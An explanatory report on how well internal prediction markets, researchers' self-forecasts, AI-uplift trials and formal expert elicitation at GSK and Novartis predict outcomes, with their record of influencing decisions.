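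Schwarz reports that he later found that Google's second market was also well calibrated and had an optimism bias. He adds that Prophit's traders bet like the people sitting within a few feet of them, so the market reflected fewer independent opinions than the number of traders suggests.

### Decisions that the markets affected

For six quarters in a row, Google set and missed an objective to hire a senior executive to lead an important new project. Prophit's traders had given the hire a very low chance. At a company-wide meeting, a senior executive called the betting "extremely harsh" and joked about being outraged at the lack of flattery. The speaker then said that management had investigated the problem, adjusted its plans for the new team and made hard decisions about what kind of candidate it wanted. Google made the hire that quarter.

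An executive publicly mentioned the prices while explaining a change of plan, which is better evidence of influence than the intelligence agencies' market ever produced. It is weaker evidence that the forecast was valuable, because after six failures anyone could have predicted a seventh from the base rate. The prices may have mattered mainly because they showed the whole company that its staff did not believe the target, which is more embarrassing than just missing it. Management might also have solved the problem without the market.

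The case shows why accuracy is an awkward measure for a market meant to change decisions. Suppose traders put the chance of a hire at 10%, and executives respond by making the hire that quarter. The forecast's Brier score is then 0.81, which is very poor, even though the forecast led to the hire the company needed. Traders who expect management to react should also raise their bids, which weakens the warning.

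Ford said in 2011 that it had decided against a bike carrier and an in-car vacuum cleaner based on trading in its features market. The market was biased towards optimism, so rejecting the least popular ideas was probably reasonable, but nobody knows how the features would have sold because Ford did not build them.

Cowgill and Zitzewitz had hoped to run a test at Google by choosing at random which objectives would have markets. They gave up after calculating that they could detect only an implausibly large effect, even though few companies have more objectives to experiment on than Google. Google advises staff to set objectives that they will meet about 65% of the time. If 40 objectives had markets and 40 did not, the markets would have to raise the success rate from 65% to about 90% for the test to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

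Cowgill and Zitzewitz know of four cases, at different companies, in which senior management closed or limited a market after it forecast problems with a project. One of the projects became a well-known debacle, which they could not name. They suggest several reasons. Executives may prefer that nobody can measure a project's quality until it is finished. They may already know about the problem and not want the rest of the staff to hear of it. In a company with public shareholders, a price that reveals a coming failure may also be inside information, and the company might then have to restrict its employees' share trading or tell investors early. Google avoided markets on the objectives that mattered most to its share price, such as advertising revenue.

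### Waymo and Gleangen

Schwarz joined Google in 2014 and read Cowgill's message about the lost internal product. In 2019 he was working at Waymo, the self-driving car company that grew out of Google, and he first tried the idea there. Waymo's engineers disagreed about which projects would do most to prevent collisions, and the answer affected which ones the company should work on first. Schwarz built a prototype market to forecast his team's safety measurements and showed the forecasts to every senior manager who would meet him.

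One vice-president objected to the forecasts because, he said, they would help divisions share their safety measurements. His division was trying to restrict such information. Waymo had sued Uber in 2017, alleging that a former engineer had stolen its trade secrets, and had become stricter about access to data. A market needs many people to see the relevant facts, and its price reveals a summary of them to everyone else, so more accurate forecasts would not have removed his objection. Schwarz found no support from management and returned to Google in less than a year.

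In April 2020, a month after Google's parent company sent its employees home because of the pandemic, he launched Gleangen. Its first markets were on when offices would reopen and when vaccines would arrive. Several showed a high probability of new pandemic policies long before Google adopted them. By December 2021, more than 10,000 employees had made over 175,000 predictions, most of them confidential, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday*. By late 2022, about 15,000 people had placed a bet, roughly 8% of the workforce and ten times as many as had used Prophit.

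Gleangen was popular, but none of Schwarz's three managers in this period approved of his spending a day a week on it, which official policy still allowed. He wrote and resolved more than a thousand markets while doing another job, and once spent a weekend putting up flyers in Google's bathrooms. Gleangen became his full-time job only in early 2022.

He also worked in supply chain forecasting, which looked like an ideal use for the market. Google relies on these forecasts to buy computers, power and land for its data centres. If the forecasts are too high, Google can waste hundreds of millions of dollars, and if they are too low, its main products can run short of computing power. Most of the managers accepted that Gleangen would make the forecasts more accurate, but Google rewarded them for other things. Hundreds of people produced or used the forecasts, so managers had to make them transparent,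 easy to adjust and compatible with other systems, and someone had to be accountable for them. Google also used the forecasting process to allocate scarce resources among parts of the business. A market price would not give managers reasons to offer a team that had lost servers, and they could not adjust it after a negotiation.

The last failure was the choice of questions. In 2022 Schwarz and the leaders of Google's language model teams set up a forecasting contest with prizes. Its questions included whether Google would add a language model to Gmail by spring 2023, and how large its next model would be. Six months into the contest, OpenAI released ChatGPT and Google's executives rushed to respond. Schwarz concludes that the executives would have wanted to know whether Microsoft would add such a model to Outlook and how large OpenAI's next model would be. He had left Google in October, the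 month before the release, so he didn't see the response from inside.

He concludes from this that companies should forecast their rivals, because such questions don't threaten anyone's project or require confidential data from colleagues. Koch's results fit this advice, since its markets on outside events showed almost no bias. But staff know less about a competitor's plans than about their own, and a company cannot fix a rival's schedule as Google fixed its executive search. A forecast about Microsoft would have been useful only if Google's executives were prepared to change their plans because of it. Schwarz thinks it "conceivable" that many of them would have consulted such forecasts, but this is a guess, since they had not asked for any.

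Gleangen continued after its founder left. It moved to Google's behavioural economics team in 2022. In a 2026 piece in Asterisk, Schwarz still called it Google's current internal market. Google has published no evidence that Gleangen improved a decision.

### Whether the markets are worth their cost

In October 2021, the forecasters Misha Yagudin, Nuño Sempere and Eli Lifland advised Upstart, an AI lending company, not to adopt an internal prediction market. They asked whether the improvement in decisions would be worth more than the market's cost, most of which is staff time. If 20 employees who earn $50 to $500 an hour each spend one to four hours on a market, it costs between $1,000 and $40,000. They estimated that Google paid about $1.5 million in wages for the time employees spent trading, with a range from $50,000 to $15 million.

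They also list less visible drawbacks. Somebody has to write questions that are precise enough to settle, relevant to a decision and interesting enough to attract traders, and few questions are all three. A market divides colleagues into winners and losers, and gives some of them a reason to hope a project fails. Its benefits may be real but too small to notice, in which case the company drops it after the trial. They accuse academics of overstating the case for markets. Hewlett-Packard's market, for example, forecast printer sales better than the company's own process did, but it seems to have ended when the academics who helped run it left.

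The three disagree about what the poor record means. Sempere argues that if these markets were as good as their supporters say, companies such as Google and Microsoft would have kept using them after their trials, and others would have adopted them too. Yagudin thinks that companies overlook many good management techniques, so lack of adoption proves little, but he worries about morale. He would consider small contests among engineers or data scientists. Lifland is unsure and would start with cheaper methods, such as asking people for anonymous estimates, showing them each other's reasons and asking again. He would try a market only if those helped.

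When they wrote this, Gleangen had already been running for 18 months, though Google did not announce it publicly until that December. This does not refute Sempere, because the project had no official staff at the time, so Google was tolerating the market rather than paying for it.

Hanson argues that companies haven't adopted prediction markets because the markets expose the gap between the goals people state and the ones they pursue. For example, a manager who runs a hiring committee may want the candidate who will be the best ally, and would not welcome a public forecast of who will be best for the company. The four markets that managers closed or limited after bad forecasts support this view. If Hanson is right, a market can be worth more than it costs the company and still be unwelcome to the people who decide whether to keep it. Sempere replies that companies buy software that forecasts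 sales or supply, so managers can't be hostile to accurate forecasts in general. He finds high costs and limited usefulness more convincing explanations.

Cost doesn't explain the supply chain case well. A market that costs $40,000 pays for itself if it has more than a 4% chance of preventing a $1 million mistake, and the possible mistakes at Google's data centres were hundreds of times larger. The managers there didn't dispute the accuracy either, but they lacked a reason to accept the disruption. Schwarz now largely blames himself for this. Cowgill had advised him to treat each group of managers as a client and adapt the product to the decisions they had to make, and he says he did too little of it.

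AI may reduce the cost of the forecasts themselves. In June 2024, Google DeepMind researcher Sarah Pratt and members of the Gleangen team compared Gleangen's bettors with PaLM 2, an earlier Google language model. Schwarz reports that the model did much better than chance but was not nearly as accurate as the human crowd. AI forecasters have since caught up with skilled humans on public questions. But to forecast an internal deadline, an AI system would need much of the confidential information that the Waymo vice-president wanted to restrict.

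### Bets on confidential information and Anthropic's market

Public prediction markets have made inside information about release dates more valuable to employees. Sites such as Polymarket and Kalshi take real-money bets on when an AI company will release its next model, and bets on one OpenAI model reached nearly $10 million in December 2025, according to The Information. That month, a few Polymarket accounts bet that OpenAI would release a new model by 13 December. It released GPT-5.2 on 11 December, and four of the accounts together made more than $13,000. The Information reported suspicions that employees were behind such bets, but did not establish who owned the accounts.

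OpenAI fired an employee who it said had used its confidential information on prediction markets, according to Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI*. In May 2026, federal prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering. *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Southern District of New York, alleges that the engineer made about $1.2 million on Polymarket by using confidential Google data. Google said the engineer had found the material with a tool available to all employees, according to ABC57's *Federal prosecutors charge Google engineer for allegedly using insider info*.

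Employers have tightened their rules in response. Apple now restricts its employees' use of prediction markets, as AppleInsider's *Apple officially restricts employee participation in prediction markets* (2026) reports. At least half of the largest US banks, those that regulators consider important to the whole financial system, limit their staff's personal trades, according to Haque (2026), in *Could a prediction market bet get you fired by your bank?*

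These rules concern outside betting, and none of the cases is known to have involved an internal market. But an internal market creates a temptation to bet outside the company. Suppose the internal price implies an 85% chance that a model will be released by the end of the month, while a public site sells the same contract for 55 cents. Any employee who can see the internal price can expect to make 30 cents on each contract, a return of about 55%, without knowing anything else about the model. Using play money in the internal market does not remove the temptation, because the employee can still use the information elsewhere.

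A company can reduce the risk by admitting fewer people or avoiding sensitive questions, but either change may remove what made the market useful. Prophit depended on figures that everyone at Google could see. A small market can work. Koch invited 58 people to its market, and 57 took part, making an average of 220 trades each, but the questions were mostly about public events. An AI lab that limited a market on its next model to 57 people might leave out the engineer who knows that the training run is going badly.

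Anthropic has tried an internal market. Keri Warr, a member of its technical staff, announced it at a forecasting conference in the summer of 2024 and said it had a "focus on decision-makers". That sounds like Cowgill's advice to start with the people who will use the forecasts, but Schwarz, who reported the announcement, does not describe how the market works or who can trade. Anthropic has not published any results, such as participation figures or accuracy scores, or said whether the market has affected a decision about a model.

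## How well researchers forecast their own experiments

Most of the people who bet on Google's internal project deadlines did not run those projects. The scientist in charge of an experiment knows more about it than a colleague does, but also has a stronger motive to believe it will succeed. Whether a lab should collect researchers' forecasts of their own experiments depends on whether that knowledge improves the forecasts more than the motive biases them.

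### Clinical trial leaders

Benjamin, Hey and colleagues (2022), in *Principal investigators over-optimistically forecast scientific and operational outcomes for clinical trials*, asked scientists leading newly registered trials to forecast how their own trials would go, then waited for the results. They emailed the leaders of 4,443 trials within seven months of registration, and 740 replied. Each respondent gave separate probabilities that the trial would find a statistically significant benefit on its primary outcome (the main measure of whether a treatment works), recruit its full target number of patients, and close by the planned date.

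| | Primary outcome | Full recruitment | On-time closure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trials with a known result | 104 | 281 | 536 |
| Leaders' average forecast | 59.6% | 78.8% | 72.2% |
| Actual rate | 43.3% | 42.7% | 13.4% |
| Leaders' Brier score | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.52 |
| Brier score of the base rate | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.14 |
| AUC | 0.77 | 0.64 | 0.55 |

The leaders were too optimistic about all three outcomes, especially about finishing on time. Always forecasting 50% would give a Brier score of 0.25. The leaders' forecasts were no better than that on the primary outcome and much worse on the other two.

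The trial leaders also forecast recruitment and closure less accurately than the base rate did. For closure, the base rate was 27.3%, the share of comparable trials that had finished on time. This was twice the actual rate among the leaders' trials, probably because the comparison left out unfinished trials, but it still scored far better than the leaders' forecasts.

The last row of the table measures discrimination using the AUC (area under the curve). This is the chance that a randomly chosen successful trial had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failed one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The leaders' probabilities were too high, but they still ranked trials better than chance, with an AUC of 0.77 on the primary outcome. A funder choosing between a trial that would succeed and one that would fail would therefore pick the right one about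 three times in four by following the leaders' forecasts.

The ranking of the leaders' forecasts for on-time closure was close to random. If every leader had given the group's average forecast of 72%, the Brier score would have been 0.46 instead of 0.52, so the differences between their forecasts made the score worse.

The penalty for miscalibration was 0.064 for the primary outcome, 0.150 for recruitment and 0.406 for closure. A lab could have removed roughly this much of the error by adjusting the forecasts to match how often the events happened.

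| | Leaders' score after adjustment | Score from knowing only the actual rate |
|---|---|---|
| Primary outcome | 0.19 | 0.25 |
| Full recruitment | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| On-time closure | 0.11 | 0.12 |

Adjusted forecasts of the primary outcome would have been clearly better than the actual rate alone. For closure, the adjustment improves the score by giving the leaders' forecasts almost no weight. A lab that wants to know when a trial will finish should therefore look up how long similar trials took, but it has reason to also ask the leader which treatment will work. These figures overstate what a lab could achieve on new trials, because the adjustment was tested on the same trials used to work it out.

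The survey may have understated what the leaders knew. It arrived by email, took five minutes and offered no payment for accuracy. The formal elicitation that GSK and Novartis use before drug trials is a much stronger way to collect judgement. Nearly all the forecasts were multiples of five. Some leaders may have wanted to project confidence, and only 17% of those invited replied.

Some forecasts were hard to justify whatever the results. If a trial's designers assume a realistic effect and give the trial an 80% chance of detecting it, its leader should rarely be more than 80% confident of success. Yet 22% of the leaders put their chance of success on the primary outcome at 90% or more.

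Asking a colleague in the same field might not correct for a researcher's optimism. An earlier study of neurology trials, cited by Benjamin and colleagues, found that scientists involved in a trial were not noticeably more optimistic about the treatment than independent experts.

The forecasts went to researchers studying forecasting, not to anyone deciding whether a trial should begin, so the study doesn't show whether forecasts improve decisions. It does suggest that they could have mattered for some trials, because sixteen leaders gave their own newly registered trials at most a 10% chance of recruiting enough patients. A trial with too few patients exposes them to risk without properly answering the research question. An ethics committee that saw such a forecast would have good reason to ask why the trial should start.

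### Replicating published experiments

Biologists also rely on forecasts when they decide which published findings to build on. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology repeated experiments from prominent papers. For *Can cancer researchers accurately judge whether preclinical reports will reproduce?* (2017), Benjamin, Mandel and Kimmelman asked 138 cancer researchers and 58 trainees to forecast the project's first six mouse studies. On average, the researchers gave a 75% chance that a repeat would again be statistically significant, and a 50% chance that its effect would be at least as large as the original. Five of the six studies had results when the paper came out, and none met either criterion.

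If each of the five studies had an independent 75% chance of success, all five would fail only about once in a thousand times, so the average forecast was almost certainly too high. Five studies are too few to show by how much, since a true success rate of 30% would still produce five failures 17% of the time. The results also can't measure discrimination, the ability to tell which studies are more likely to succeed, because when every study fails, whoever gives the lowest forecasts gets the best score, whatever their reasons.

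This makes the findings about expertise less certain. Researchers whose own work was closest to a study forecast significance less accurately than those whose work was further away, with Brier scores of 0.61 and 0.52, though the gap was only marginally significant. Researchers who were more confident in their forecasts also did worse, and those whose papers had been cited more did better. Any of these differences might disappear in a set of studies where some repeats succeeded.

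Scientists at the drug company Amgen had already reported that they could reproduce only 11% of the cancer studies they tried. Someone who used that figure as a base rate, and ignored everything about the five experiments, would have scored about 0.01, which is better than the specialists did. The specialists may have scored poorly because knowing an experiment well draws attention to its details and away from how often similar experiments fail.

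A failed repeat does not prove that the original finding was wrong. Critics considered two of the repeats uninterpretable, and news reports described two of the five as confirming the underlying biological claim. The forecasters may have judged the biology well but underestimated how hard it is for another laboratory to repeat the procedure. Misjudging either one could waste much of the work of a lab about to spend a year building on the finding.

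Researchers have had more success forecasting replications in the social sciences, although the record is mixed. According to Benjamin and colleagues, economists' forecasts of which laboratory economics experiments would replicate correlated significantly with the outcomes and beat a prediction market on the same experiments. In a psychology project, the market beat the individual forecasts, which did not correlate significantly with the results. Two conflicting results are not enough to show whether a lab should run a market or average individual forecasts.

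Forecasts can correlate with replication results only if some replications succeed and others fail. That happened in the economics and psychology projects but not in the five cancer studies, so the cancer studies could not show whether forecasters can tell strong findings from weak ones. Psychology replications may also be easier to forecast because much of what determines the result, such as the number of participants, is visible in the paper. A mouse experiment can fail because of a detail of technique that the original laboratory never wrote down.

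Averaging the cancer researchers' forecasts would not have removed the optimism they shared.

### Whether AI makes developers faster

AI labs have a similar problem when they ask staff how much AI speeds up their work. In 2025 METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers. The developers chose 246 tasks from their to-do lists and estimated how long each would take with and without AI tools. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task.

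The developers expected AI to reduce their time on tasks by 24%. Tasks took 19% longer when they could use it (95% confidence interval: 2% to 39% longer). After finishing the work, they still believed AI had reduced their time by about 20%.

The trial leaders had to forecast events that were years away, but these developers misjudged work they had just done. Experience didn't correct them because nobody did the same task with and without AI. A developer who spends two hours on a task with AI never learns that it would have taken an hour and 40 minutes without it. Staff surveys about the value of AI, such as Anthropic's, could contain the same error.

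The measured slowdown is a poor guide to other developers. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalysed the trial, assuming that its effect would vary between settings as much as effects in medicine and economics do. It put the probability of a slowdown on average at 66% to 79%, and found the results compatible with large speed-ups in other settings. This doesn't make the developers' own forecasts any more accurate, because they were about the tasks METR measured.

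The tools have also improved greatly since the trial. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 developers, ten of whom had been in the first. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, February 2026) explains why the second experiment's results were unreliable. Returning developers took 18% less time with AI and new ones 4% less, but both confidence intervals included zero. The true speed-up was probably larger, because the people and tasks that benefited most from AI were missing. Some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back some tasks they didn't want to do without it. METR had also cut pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made it harder to recruit people who disliked working without AI.

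Because AI tools had become so popular, researchers lost much of the comparison group they needed to measure how well the tools work. METR (2026) suggested several alternatives, including shorter experiments with higher pay and giving everyone the same task. It also surveyed 349 technical workers, who reported that AI had increased the value of their work by a median of 1.4 to 2 times. METR warned that there were reasons to doubt the size of this effect.

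METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of the fixed-task design. METR randomly assigned participants either Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6, and gave them eight hours of active work to make a program for fine-tuning AI models run faster. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. People may be more willing to accept an older model than no model, which would keep a comparison group in the experiment. But the pilot measures the difference between two models, not the total benefit of using AI, and it does not test whether participants could have predicted that difference.

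### Predicting which AI research idea will work

Labs choose research projects before seeing the results, so a reliable way to compare proposals would save time and computing power. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) tested whether AI models could compare proposals the way experienced AI safety researchers do. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote proposals for safety experiments. Four researchers, working alone, scored each set of proposals, then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

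Before discussion, researchers agreed on which of two proposals was better only 53% of the time. Afterward, they agreed 68% of the time when counting only preferences held with strong confidence. Some of the earlier disagreements were about whether a technique would work, and others arose because someone had misread the proposal. Agreement was measured between researchers from different discussion pairs, so the increase does not merely reflect people persuading their partners. Counting only confident preferences may also have raised agreement by removing the closest decisions.

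The final test has 92 pairs of proposals with a large gap in score. Estimated human agreement on these pairs is 77%. The best AI model, Claude Fable 5, chose the researchers' preferred proposal 60% of the time, which is about two standard errors above guessing with 92 pairs. Baig and colleagues report that the models' scores ranged from about 41% to 60%, which is roughly the range that guessing would produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol scored near chance, although both were among the strongest models on general tests of AI agents.

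The 77% doesn't show how accurately researchers predict successful research, because nobody ran the proposed experiments. A model that agrees with the researchers scores well even if they are wrong. The cancer researchers also leaned the same way, and all five experiments failed. In *IdeaTaste* (2026), experts reviewed AI-written proposals alongside research that people published in 2026, without knowing which was which. The AI proposals trailed the published research most on expected success, but this rating also measures only what experts expect to work.

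*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) scores research choices by their results on eight AI research tasks, such as selecting training data for a language model. A human expert or an AI model chooses an experiment, a separate AI agent writes the code and reports the result, and the expert or model uses that result to choose the next experiment. Since the same agent does the programming for everyone, differences in the final score should come mainly from how participants choose and interpret experiments.

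At least two experts attempted each task, and the comparison used the best attempt. The experts needed an estimated 2.3 times as much computing time as Claude Opus 5.5 to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and an average Opus 5.5 run cost about a thirtieth as much as an expert's. For Claude Fable 5.1, the estimated ratio was 1.68, but its interval included values below 1, so the model was not clearly better than the experts.

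The results may differ from those in TASTE because models in TasteVal get feedback. They can see that a first choice failed and try something else, while models in TASTE have to judge a proposal from its text alone. Jaffe and Sherburn deliberately built tasks that give quick feedback and are easy to score. Anthropic reported a similar success in August 2026, when AI agents that could test their methods found ways to reduce AI misbehaviour that worked better than experienced researchers' ideas. For research of this kind, a lab may gain more from running many cheap experiments than from predicting which one will succeed, but a drug company can't run a large clinical trial 40 times to find the best version.

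### Learning from past forecasts

Slow feedback makes it hard for individual researchers to notice that they are too optimistic. Suppose a trial leader always gives a 60% chance of success on the primary outcome, and the true chance is 43%. The leader would need results from about 70 independent trials to have an 80% chance of detecting the error, and most people will never lead that many. A lab could detect it sooner by pooling the records of all its trial leaders.

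Optimism about deadlines is much easier to detect. A leader who gives each trial a 72% chance of closing on time should expect three or four out of five to do so. If the true chance is 13%, there is an 86% chance that at most one will, so five trials are usually enough to reveal the problem if someone wrote down the original forecasts.

Benjamin and colleagues write that experts tend to forecast better when they give numbers and receive quick, clear feedback that they can compare with their forecasts. Having to answer to a sceptical audience may also help. Google's prediction market met several of these conditions and its early optimism faded, but perhaps only because traders with poor records left. The Good Judgment Project's short training did make people more accurate, though they were volunteers forecasting world events and had no experiment of their own to defend.

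Feedback cannot give forecasters facts that nobody has yet. Even a perfectly calibrated trial leader doesn't know whether a rival treatment will appear halfway through the trial, or whether chance will put healthier patients in one group. When the lab could find out the missing fact, such as whether enough patients are willing to enrol, a small feasibility study may be more useful than further forecasts. Benjamin and colleagues advise reviewers to ask for such evidence when a trial's leader is very confident.

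Base rates can also mislead when conditions change. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026), who works at METR, describes forecasting the length of software task that AI would complete half the time by the end of 2026, measured by how long the task takes a human expert. The best model at the time managed about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 by the end of the year. Cotra allowed for faster recent progress and gave a median of 24 hours. A model released within weeks reached about 12 hours, with an uncertainty range of 5 to 66, and by March Cotra considered the forecast much too conservative. An AI lab that lowered every forecast because its researchers are usually optimistic would have made this error worse.

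## Expert elicitation before drug trials at GSK and Novartis

GSK and Novartis, two large drug companies, collect forecasts about their trials through expert elicitation, a formal procedure for turning specialists' judgement into a probability distribution. GSK has used this procedure since 2014. Both companies give the forecasts to the people who decide which trials to fund. The trial leaders' forecasts were collected much less carefully, and nobody used them to decide whether a trial should go ahead.

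The most expensive decision is usually whether to start phase 3. Phase 1 trials mainly check that people can tolerate a drug, and phase 2 trials look for signs that it works and for the right dose. Phase 3 trials are much larger and are meant to convince regulators. Phase 2 trials often enroll patients with milder disease, treat them for less time or measure benefit differently than phase 3 will, so the company has to judge how much of the effect will appear in phase 3.

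### How the Sheffield method works

Both companies use the Sheffield Elicitation Framework (SHELF), a free package of instructions, forms and software that dates from 2008. Dallow, Best and Montague (2017), in *Better Decision Making in Drug Development Through Adoption of Formal Prior Elicitation*, describe how GSK uses it. The project's staff choose experts from inside and outside the company and define exactly what the experts will estimate. This might be the true average difference in symptoms between patients on the drug and patients on a placebo, meaning the difference an infinitely large trial would find. The staff also write a dossier of the relevant evidence so that everyone starts from the same facts, and the experts get about an hour of training in probability.

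Each expert then privately gives a probability distribution for the effect. GSK prefers a method called roulette, in which the expert places chips on a grid of possible values. Someone who puts 5 of 20 chips on effects between 1 and 2 gives that range a 25% probability. Software fits a curve to the chips and shows it to the expert, who can correct it. GSK first asked for medians and quartiles, but some experts misunderstood these and produced U-shaped curves that did not represent their beliefs.

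Next, a facilitator reveals all the curves and asks the experts to explain their differences. Finally, the group agrees on one distribution that represents what a rational, impartial observer could believe after hearing the whole discussion. The experts can therefore keep their personal opinions. The facilitator asks what probability this observer would give to the effect being below each of three values, and the software fits a curve to the answers.

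Experts make their first judgements privately and so independently, but a confident speaker could still sway the others in the group stage, so much depends on the facilitator. A company could avoid this by averaging the private curves instead. GSK sometimes does so when the curves are similar, but Dallow and colleagues advise against it when experts strongly disagree, because the average may match nobody's view. In a thesis at Newcastle University, Williams compared several ways of combining experts' judgements for a study of a diagnostic test. All of them did better than a randomly selected expert, and the best were SHELF and the Classical Method, which gives more weight to experts who do well on test questions.

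Optimism is harder to remove, because the people who know most about a drug are often on its project team or treat patients who badly need it. GSK shows these experts how often comparable drugs have succeeded. It may also ask them separately how likely the drug is to work at all and how large its effect would be if it did. When the questions are combined, experts who consider a harmful effect impossible tend to shift their whole probability curve upwards to keep it above zero, which leaves too little probability near zero.

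### From an uncertain effect to a chance of success

Drug companies have long planned trials around power, the probability that a trial succeeds if the drug has the assumed effect. Most late trials have 90% power, but far fewer than 90% succeed, largely because the assumed effect is often wrong. *Quantitative decision making for investment in global health intervention trials* (Stylianou, Blanks and colleagues, 2022) explains that at major milestones GSK used to present a trial's power as its chance of success, but stopped because of this mismatch.

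GSK now uses assurance, which is the average of the power over all the effects that the experts consider possible, weighted by their probabilities. Best, in *Using prior elicitation and Bayesian thinking to help shape decision making*, a talk from December 2015, gives this example:

| Possible true effect | Experts' probability of that effect | Power at that effect | Contribution to assurance |
|---|---|---|---|
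| 3 | 10% | 99.8% | 9.9% |
| 2 | 40% | 90% | 36% |
| 1 | 30% | 36% | 10.8% |
| 0 | 20% | 2.5% | 0.5% |

The protocol for this trial would report 90% power because its designers assumed an effect of 2. The last column is the product of the two before it, and its values add up to an assurance of 57%.

When the effect can take any value, an integral replaces the sum:

assurance = ∫ P(success | δ) × p(δ) dδ

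where δ is the true effect and p(δ) is the experts' distribution for it, known as the prior.

Suppose a trial's estimate has a standard error of 1, and success means an estimate above 1.96. If the true effect is exactly 2.8, the power is 80%. If the experts' prior is instead a normal distribution with a mean of 2.8 and a standard deviation of 2, the estimate varies because of both the trial's random error and the uncertainty about the drug. Its variance is 1² + 2² = 5, so its standard deviation is about 2.24. The threshold is 0.84 below the mean, or 0.38 standard deviations, which gives an assurance of about 65%.

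A larger trial helps less than the power calculation suggests. Four times as many patients would halve the standard error and lower the threshold to 0.98, which would raise power to almost 100% but assurance only to 81%. No trial of this drug could have an assurance above 92%, because the experts see an 8% chance that its true effect is zero or harmful.

Abellan, Bonnet and colleagues (2022), in *Implementation and practical aspects of quantitative decision-making in clinical drug development*, point out that assurance can be close to 50% either because the prior is very vague or because experts are fairly sure that the effect is right at the threshold for success. More research might help in the first case but probably not in the second, so a board needs to see the prior as well as the assurance. They also say that no single level of assurance is right for every trial. A drug for an untreatable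 disease may be worth testing at a level that would be too low in a crowded market.

### What changed at GSK

One GSK project combined two existing drugs to treat rhinitis, an inflammation of the nose. The phase 2 trial had exposed patients to controlled amounts of an allergen, while phase 3 would test the combination in everyday conditions. Six experts produced a prior that gave an assurance of about 55%, compared with about 80% from a statistical model based on earlier trials.

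Because of the lower figure, the team favoured running its two phase 3 trials one after the other instead of at the same time, so that GSK could cancel the second if the first failed. If the first had a 40% chance of failing, for example, this would save 40% of the second trial's cost on average, but it would cause a delay.

Dallow and colleagues consider the model's 80% too optimistic. They had good reason to trust the experts more, because the model allowed for the combination being worse than one of its ingredients, which made no scientific sense. But they do not report how the phase 3 trials turned out, so we can't tell which figure was closer.

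In another case, a disagreement between experts exposed a problem with a trial's design. The drug was for a rare disease with occasional flare-ups, and GSK wanted to know how many patients on a placebo would have one during the trial. To join, patients needed at least two flare-ups in the past year and four weeks of stable treatment just before the trial. One physician suspected that doctors eager to enrol patients would temporarily reduce the patients' usual treatment to cause flare-ups, then restore it in time for the four stable weeks. The trial would then fill with stable patients who were unlikely to have a flare-up even on a placebo, so there would be few flare-ups for the drug to prevent. A second physician expected doctors to follow the intention of the rules.

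The group could not agree, so GSK's decision-makers received two priors for the placebo group, each with its own assurance. The team also rewrote the entry criteria to make the problem less likely. The private forecasts were useful because they showed that two specialists had different trials in mind, which an average would have hidden. A red team asked to attack the protocol might have found the same flaw.

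Best reports that the programme cut the size of one phase 3 trial by 25%, which saved more than £15 million and eight months. It also led several teams to add futility analyses, which are checks partway through a trial that can stop it if success has become unlikely. *Practical experiences of adopting assurance as a quantitative framework*, by Crisp, Best and colleagues, describes further cases in which assurance affected trial designs or reviews of proposals. GSK changed specific plans in these examples, but nothing shows that the new plans were better, and the accounts come from the people who ran the programme. A smaller trial, for example, could miss an effect that the original would have found.

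Best also describes a forecast that came too late to help. A phase 2 trial of a drug for a rare disease was under way when experts, who had not seen its results, gave the drug a 25% chance of working. The trial failed, and GSK dropped its plans for phase 3. The phase 2 trial's assurance, calculated retrospectively, was only 21%, and Best asks whether GSK should have planned a futility analysis.

GSK has also used the method outside its own drug development. With Save the Children and several research institutions, it assessed a proposed trial in Kenya of sunflower oil on the skin of very small newborns. A fall in deaths of at least 15% would count as positive, less than 10% as negative, and anything between as a reason to look at other measures, such as weight gain. The panel's judgements implied a 47% chance of a positive result, a 45% chance of a negative one and an 8% chance of something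 in between. Stylianou and colleagues conclude that the trial would probably give a clear answer, though this is partly because the middle range is so narrow. The experts also never met to challenge each other's reasons, which SHELF requires them to do.

### Novartis and the industry's record

Novartis begins with historical success rates and uses expert judgement where data run out. Hampson, Bornkamp and colleagues (2021), in *Improving the assessment of the probability of success in late stage drug*, development, set out its method for drugs at the end of phase 2. Success means more than a statistically significant trial. Regulators must approve the drug, and its benefits must be large enough for health systems and insurers to pay for it. The calculation is roughly

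probability of success = P(enough benefit in phase 3) × P(no serious safety problem) × P(approval and market access, given both)

The first term has to correct for luck in phase 2. Companies continue with drugs that did well, some of them by chance, so the phase 2 results of these drugs overstate their effects on average. Novartis therefore starts with a prior that puts some weight on the drug having no useful advantage and the rest on its effect being close to the company's target. The weights come from the success rates of similar drugs. For one heart drug, the weight on no useful advantage was 23%. Novartis then updates the prior with the phase 2 data, which shift it more if the trials were large, and simulates phase 3 many times on a computer.

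The safety term comes from industry records. For non-cancer drugs, safety problems account for about 15% of phase 3 failures, so if 40% of similar programmes fail, the chance of avoiding a serious safety problem is 1 − 0.4 × 0.15, or 94%.

For the last term, a team rates its programme as low, medium or high risk in five areas, such as whether regulators are likely to accept the trial's design. There were no data on how much weight to give these ratings, so Novartis surveyed its senior staff and used 30 people's answers. The survey asked how many of 100 programmes with a given set of ratings would fail to win approval and market access despite good phase 3 results.

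Novartis uses SHELF when phase 2 and phase 3 differ too much for the data alone to predict the phase 3 result. The heart drug's earlier results implied a 99.8% chance that it would improve a biological marker again in phase 3. But phase 3 would count medical events and deaths, so experts had to judge what an improvement in the marker would mean for those outcomes.

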